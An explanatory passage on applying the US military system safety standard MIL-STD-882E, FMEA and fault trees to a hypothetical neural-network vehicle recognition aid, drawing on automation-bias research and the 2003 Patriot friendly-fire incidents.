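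The fault tree therefore needs an extra sensor's miss rate on the obstacles that the cameras miss, not its average miss rate. In the example with 5% hard images, 1.3% of obstacles get past all six camera channels. A radar that misses 4% of obstacles overall would bring the train within its limit only if it missed fewer than 1 in 11,000 of those. Engineers can test this by placing such obstacles in front of the radar, but they would need about 33,000 separate trials without a miss, and the test obstacles would have to resemble the ones that the cameras miss in service.

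## What can the analyses contribute to military system safety?

A weapons programme can rarely run tens of thousands of realistic trials before a system goes into service. US military engineers use a procedure that ends with a named official accepting the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, first issued in 2012, sets out this procedure for every kind of military system. FMEA and fault trees are among the analyses used in it.

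### From a hazard to a signature

An analyst first lists the hazards (conditions that could lead to unintentional death, injury or damage) and gives each a severity category. "Catastrophic" includes any death and any loss of at least $10 million, while "Negligible" includes injuries that cause no lost workdays. The analyst then estimates the probability of the accident and uses a matrix to convert severity and probability into a risk level.

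| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

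A sixth level, "Eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, so a hazard that could kill someone can never be rated Low.

The ranges come from an optional appendix, which lets the analyst choose the exposure, such as one flight hour, one missile firing or the whole life of a vehicle. The appendix is unclear about exposure, however, because it describes a Probable accident as one that will happen several times in an item's life but gives it a probability below 1 in 10. Both can be true only if the probability refers to a much shorter period.

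Before a programme exposes anyone to the hazard, the responsible authority must formally accept the risk. This makes someone accountable for relying on the risk estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users must also agree. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, the commander accepts High risks, a group or division head accepts Serious ones, and a squadron head accepts the rest (*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*, 2026).

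The 2012 edition still applies, with one amendment. A standards catalogue lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version, and the test centre's rule of May 2026 still cites it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, writes that the change added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to include requirements for reducing it. A larger revision has taken a long time. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the next edition, 882F, still needed approval.

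### A separate route for software

Like aircraft engineers, the Department of Defense doesn't give software a failure probability, because historical data can't supply one. Analysts instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines the level of rigor, which is how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. The last column gives the index for a Catastrophic accident.

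| Control category | What the software does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 |
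| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything relevant to safety nor informs anyone about it | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor tests.

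The index measures the work required rather than the risk, but if a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record a High risk and either pay for the work or ask someone to accept that risk. After the work, engineers judge how much the software contributes to the overall risk. Under the standard's guidance, they should count insufficient evidence as risk.

### Between the two routes

A neural network doesn't fit either approach well. Engineers can measure its error rate, which is a reason to treat it like hardware, but that rate may not hold when the army deploys it somewhere new.

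On the software route, a code review would examine the short program that multiplies inputs by weights. That program could be free of errors and the network could still mistake an ambulance for a tank. A requirements review is also limited, because nobody can specify in pixels what an ambulance looks like. Testing is the only work required at index 1 that directly examines how the network behaves. The analyst must therefore rely on an error rate again, which the software route was designed to avoid.

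Green noted in a 2023 presentation that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, applied the software categories to AI anyway, and wanted programmes to define how likely the machine is to succeed "most of the time".

The Pentagon is training people for the problem. *Workforce Development*, a 2024 course outline by DeLuca and Vega, includes level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a separate criticality index for machine learning functions. Until the standard contains something similar, a sensible compromise is to apply the software route to the program around the network and assign the network a measured error rate, stated with the test conditions.

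### A recognition aid for vehicles

A hypothetical aid looks for vehicles in a long-range camera image. Its network classifies each vehicle as hostile, friendly or protected (ambulances and civilian vehicles). If the network classifies a vehicle as hostile with a score above 0.9, the screen shows a recommendation to engage it. The system takes no further action unless an operator approves.

The control category for this aid is hard to choose, but Category 2 is the closest fit and leads to index 1. Category 4 fits in that the software only informs a decision, but it covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible accidents, even though the matrix also gives Category 4 an index for Catastrophic ones. Category 3 requires independent safeguards, and an operator looking at the same image may not be one. An analyst who assumed that the operator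 was independent could choose Category 3 and skip the code analysis. The choice therefore depends on whether the operator is independent, which nobody has yet tested.

The FMEA worksheet below has three rows, printed as columns. Overconfidence has its own row because the aid acts on the confidence score. Silent degradation has one because the error rate in the new theatre of operations is different. The brackets show the best basis an entry could have before deployment.

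| Worksheet column | Misclassification | Overconfidence | Silent degradation in a new theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Ambulance classified as hostile (test data) | Wrong class gets a score above 0.9 (test data) | Error rate rises without any signal (judgement) |
| Cause | Few training images of ambulances from behind (judgement) | Engineers calibrated the scores on clear images (test data) | Unfamiliar vehicles, dust and heat (judgement) |
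| Effect on the aid | Wrong recommendation if the score is high enough (test data) | Error passes the threshold (test data) | More wrong recommendations, with scores as high as before (judgement) |
| End effect | Operator may approve an attack on the ambulance (judgement) | Operator looks less carefully (test data, from trials with operators) | Same, more often (judgement) |
| Severity | Catastrophic (judgement) | Catastrophic (judgement) | Catastrophic (judgement) |
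| Occurrence | 2% of protected vehicles at the test range (test data) | Half of those errors (test data) | Unknown (nothing) |
| Detection | Operator checks the image (test data, from trials with operators) | None on the screen (judgement) | None until someone checks past answers (nothing) |

The entries with no supporting evidence are in the occurrence column, which matters most after the unit moves. Writing "nothing" there is more useful than guessing, because a guess would look the same as a measured number to the official who accepts the risk, and missing evidence should raise the assessed risk.

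Checking past answers is also harder than on a road, since nobody may be able to inspect the vehicle after an attack. Some programmes may not try to check them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the Pentagon for Congress. The survey covered 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when not knowing is more excusable.

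### The operator in the AND gate

The top event of the fault tree is an approved recommendation to engage a protected vehicle:

approved recommendation = protected vehicle in view AND (network classifies it as hostile with a high score OR display marks the wrong vehicle) AND operator approves

This tree has two minimal cut sets with three members each. One member of each set, a protected vehicle in view, is an ordinary event and not a failure, so when an ambulance is in view, two failures are enough to cause the top event. Heat haze could cause both by hiding the red cross from the network and the operator.

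Suppose the unit sees 2,000 protected vehicles during a deployment, and the aid wrongly recommends engaging 1% of them. The 1% comes from the worksheet, where the error rate is 2% and half of the errors score above 0.9. The display fault is rare enough to ignore. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Operator approves | Approved in total | Rate per protected vehicle | Risk level |
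|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the test | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Serious |
| Same conditions as the test | 20 | 50% | 10 | 1 in 200 | High |
| New theatre, five times as many errors | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1 in 40 | High |

The operator's approval rate changes the result more than the move to a new theatre does. The result also depends on the exposure chosen. In the first row, the risk is Serious per vehicle, but the chance of at least one approved attack during the deployment is about 18%, which makes the accident Frequent and the risk High. The exposure should be the whole deployment, because the commander is being asked to accept the risk for all of it.

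The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical tasks between 0.001 and 0.1. It therefore doesn't let analysts claim a probability level lower than Occasional when a major safeguard depends on a person. Applied to the aid, that rule would raise the first row from Serious to High. The rule is for test facilities, but weapons programmes could use something similar. It is still lenient, because the lower limit of Occasional in the standard's example scale is 0.001, the lowest human error rate in the complex's range.

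### How often people accept wrong advice

Error rates have been much higher in experiments on computer advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges and a computer aid, and told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, the students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

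Professionals do better, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with an aid that sometimes suggested the wrong category. When the suggestion was correct, all experience groups were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Some of the wrong answers may have differed from the aid's, so the radiologists may have accepted its advice less often than these figures imply.

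Confidence scores can make this worse. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed advice more often when it came with a high score. So an overconfident aid would be most persuasive in cases that someone ought to recheck.

In the experiment most relevant to the recognition aid, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice, and over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little more. Training that covers only the basics could therefore do harm. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, and soldiers under fire might be more careful or more hurried.

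None of these percentages should go into the fault tree unchanged, but 50% is a much better starting assumption for the approval rate than 1%. The programme can measure the rate cheaply by planting wrong recommendations in realistic exercises. If operators approve 30 out of 60, the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%. The wrong recommendations should be spread over many exercises, because an operator who sees three in an hour will stop trusting the aid.

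Time pressure could raise the approval rate. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports such a warning from a hearing in Washington.

The form of operator control also affects the risk. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a Defense Department webinar, anticipates AI systems whose decisions people can override. A distracted operator who does nothing prevents an attack that needs approval, but allows one that goes ahead unless overridden. The AND gate is the same in both cases, but the last basic event changes from "operator approves" to "operator doesn't object in time", which is probably much more likely.

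### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The incidents are relevant because a machine classified the targets and an operator was supposed to catch its mistakes. Patriot classified radar tracks using rules that people had written, not a neural network, so the incidents provide no evidence about learned errors.

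According to MIT Technology Review, the computers displayed their conclusions to the crew as icons. An operator can't see from an icon that the object is an aeroplane, so the recognition aid has an advantage if its camera image is clear.

Britain's military inquiry found that the system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were based on missiles from around the world, although tighter criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been more suitable. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In a fault tree, the criteria would be an insufficiency of specification, the probable equipment failure would be an ordinary fault, and the crew's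 approval would be an event that training made much more likely.

US reviews reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified report. SpaceNews reported that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a bigger role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, and the operators had become less skilled at tracking other aircraft as a result.

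The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly forces. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* lists nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft shot down, which gives the same share (2 of 11). With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be from about 2% to 52%.

The rate per sighting is far lower. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many of them within range of several batteries. If the batteries had tracked friendly aircraft 3 million times, an invented but plausible number, two wrongful engagements would be a rate of about 7 in 10 million. That counts as Improbable, and the risk would be only Medium on the matrix. Measured per engagement, the same two events are Frequent and the risk is High. Both calculations are valid, but the rate per sighting alone would badly mislead a commander about the risk in a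 one-month war.

### New theatres and an opponent

Engineers of civilian cars also lack data on rare conditions, but they can usually drive on the roads where the cars will operate. A military programme may have no recent images from the next theatre. If it has 12 independent images of the local type of ambulance and the network classifies all of them correctly, the true error rate for that type could still be as high as 22%. To show that the rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 such images without an error.

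Conditions also change more abruptly in military use. A taxi company can add one district at a time, while an army may move from forest to desert within weeks and meet different ambulances and dust. The standard requires programmes to reassess a risk when the mission changes or new data show that it is higher than they thought. Every move to a new theatre should trigger a reassessment of the network, with checks on a random sample of its answers in the first weeks.

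An opponent can make a network's failures more frequent by creating the conditions that cause them. Suppose the aid wrongly recommends engaging 0.5% of protected vehicles in ordinary conditions and 60% of those with a tarpaulin over the roof. If 1% of vehicles have a tarpaulin, the average is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.1%. An opponent who discovers this weakness and wants the army to discredit itself by attacking civilians can hand out tarpaulins, which raises the rate towards 60%. After engineers retrain the network, the opponent can look for another weakness.

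The 1.1% was a long-run frequency, which was meaningful as long as nobody chose the inputs deliberately. Against an opponent there is no stable frequency to estimate, because the rate depends on what the opponent knows, wants and can do, and on how the army has responded so far. Good–Turing estimates of unseen failure modes don't help either, because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the logged ones, and an opponent's inputs don't.

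The analyst can still do part of the probability calculation by splitting the basic event in two. "Opponent covers vehicles with tarpaulins" has no measurable probability, so it should stay in the tree as an assumption. "Network errs if there is a tarpaulin" has a rate of 60%, which engineers can test and reduce. An intelligent opponent may also attack several safeguards at once, for example by covering vehicles and jamming the radio on the same day. The opponent has then deliberately made the inputs to the AND gate dependent, and no common-cause share measured in peacetime would reveal this.

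### Where a wrong output meets no further barrier

These limits affect the numbers in a fault tree more than its structure. An analyst can assume that the network's output is wrong, without estimating how often that happens, and trace the error through the system to see whether anything stops it. If nothing does, the design needs another barrier, whatever the error rate. The table applies this method to the recognition aid, with two safeguards added to the original design.

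| Barrier | If haze hides the markings | If the operator trusts the aid | What an opponent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | May fail | Still works | Exploit inputs that get high scores |
| Operator looks at the same image | May fail | Fails | Disguise the vehicle |
| Software blocks recommendations near listed hospitals | Still works | Still works | Interfere with satellite positioning |
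| Second unit reports what it sees before learning the aid's answer | Works if its view is clear | Still works | Jam the radio |

The original design has only the first two barriers, and haze may make both fail. The third barrier helps near hospitals but not when an ambulance is on the road. The second unit is the best addition, provided that the system treats silence as "do not engage". Jamming the radio would then make the army miss a target but wouldn't put the ambulance at risk.

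The standard's ranking of safeguards supports this approach. It puts design changes first, then engineered devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. It advises against relying on the last group alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards, and operator approval falls mostly in that group. According to Hales, one aim of the 2023 change was to consider features such as a planned way to abort after launch. Such a feature would add a barrier after the operator's decision, although it would help only if new information arrived in time.

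A completed matrix can make a guess look authoritative. An official who sees only the rating "Serious" doesn't learn that no evidence supports the occurrence entry. The analysis should therefore go to that official with its evidence marked, as in the worksheet above, and with a list of the errors that have no further barrier to stop them.

Even when an analysis identifies a missing barrier, someone has to fund it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board's finding that the problem behind the Patriot incidents was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.
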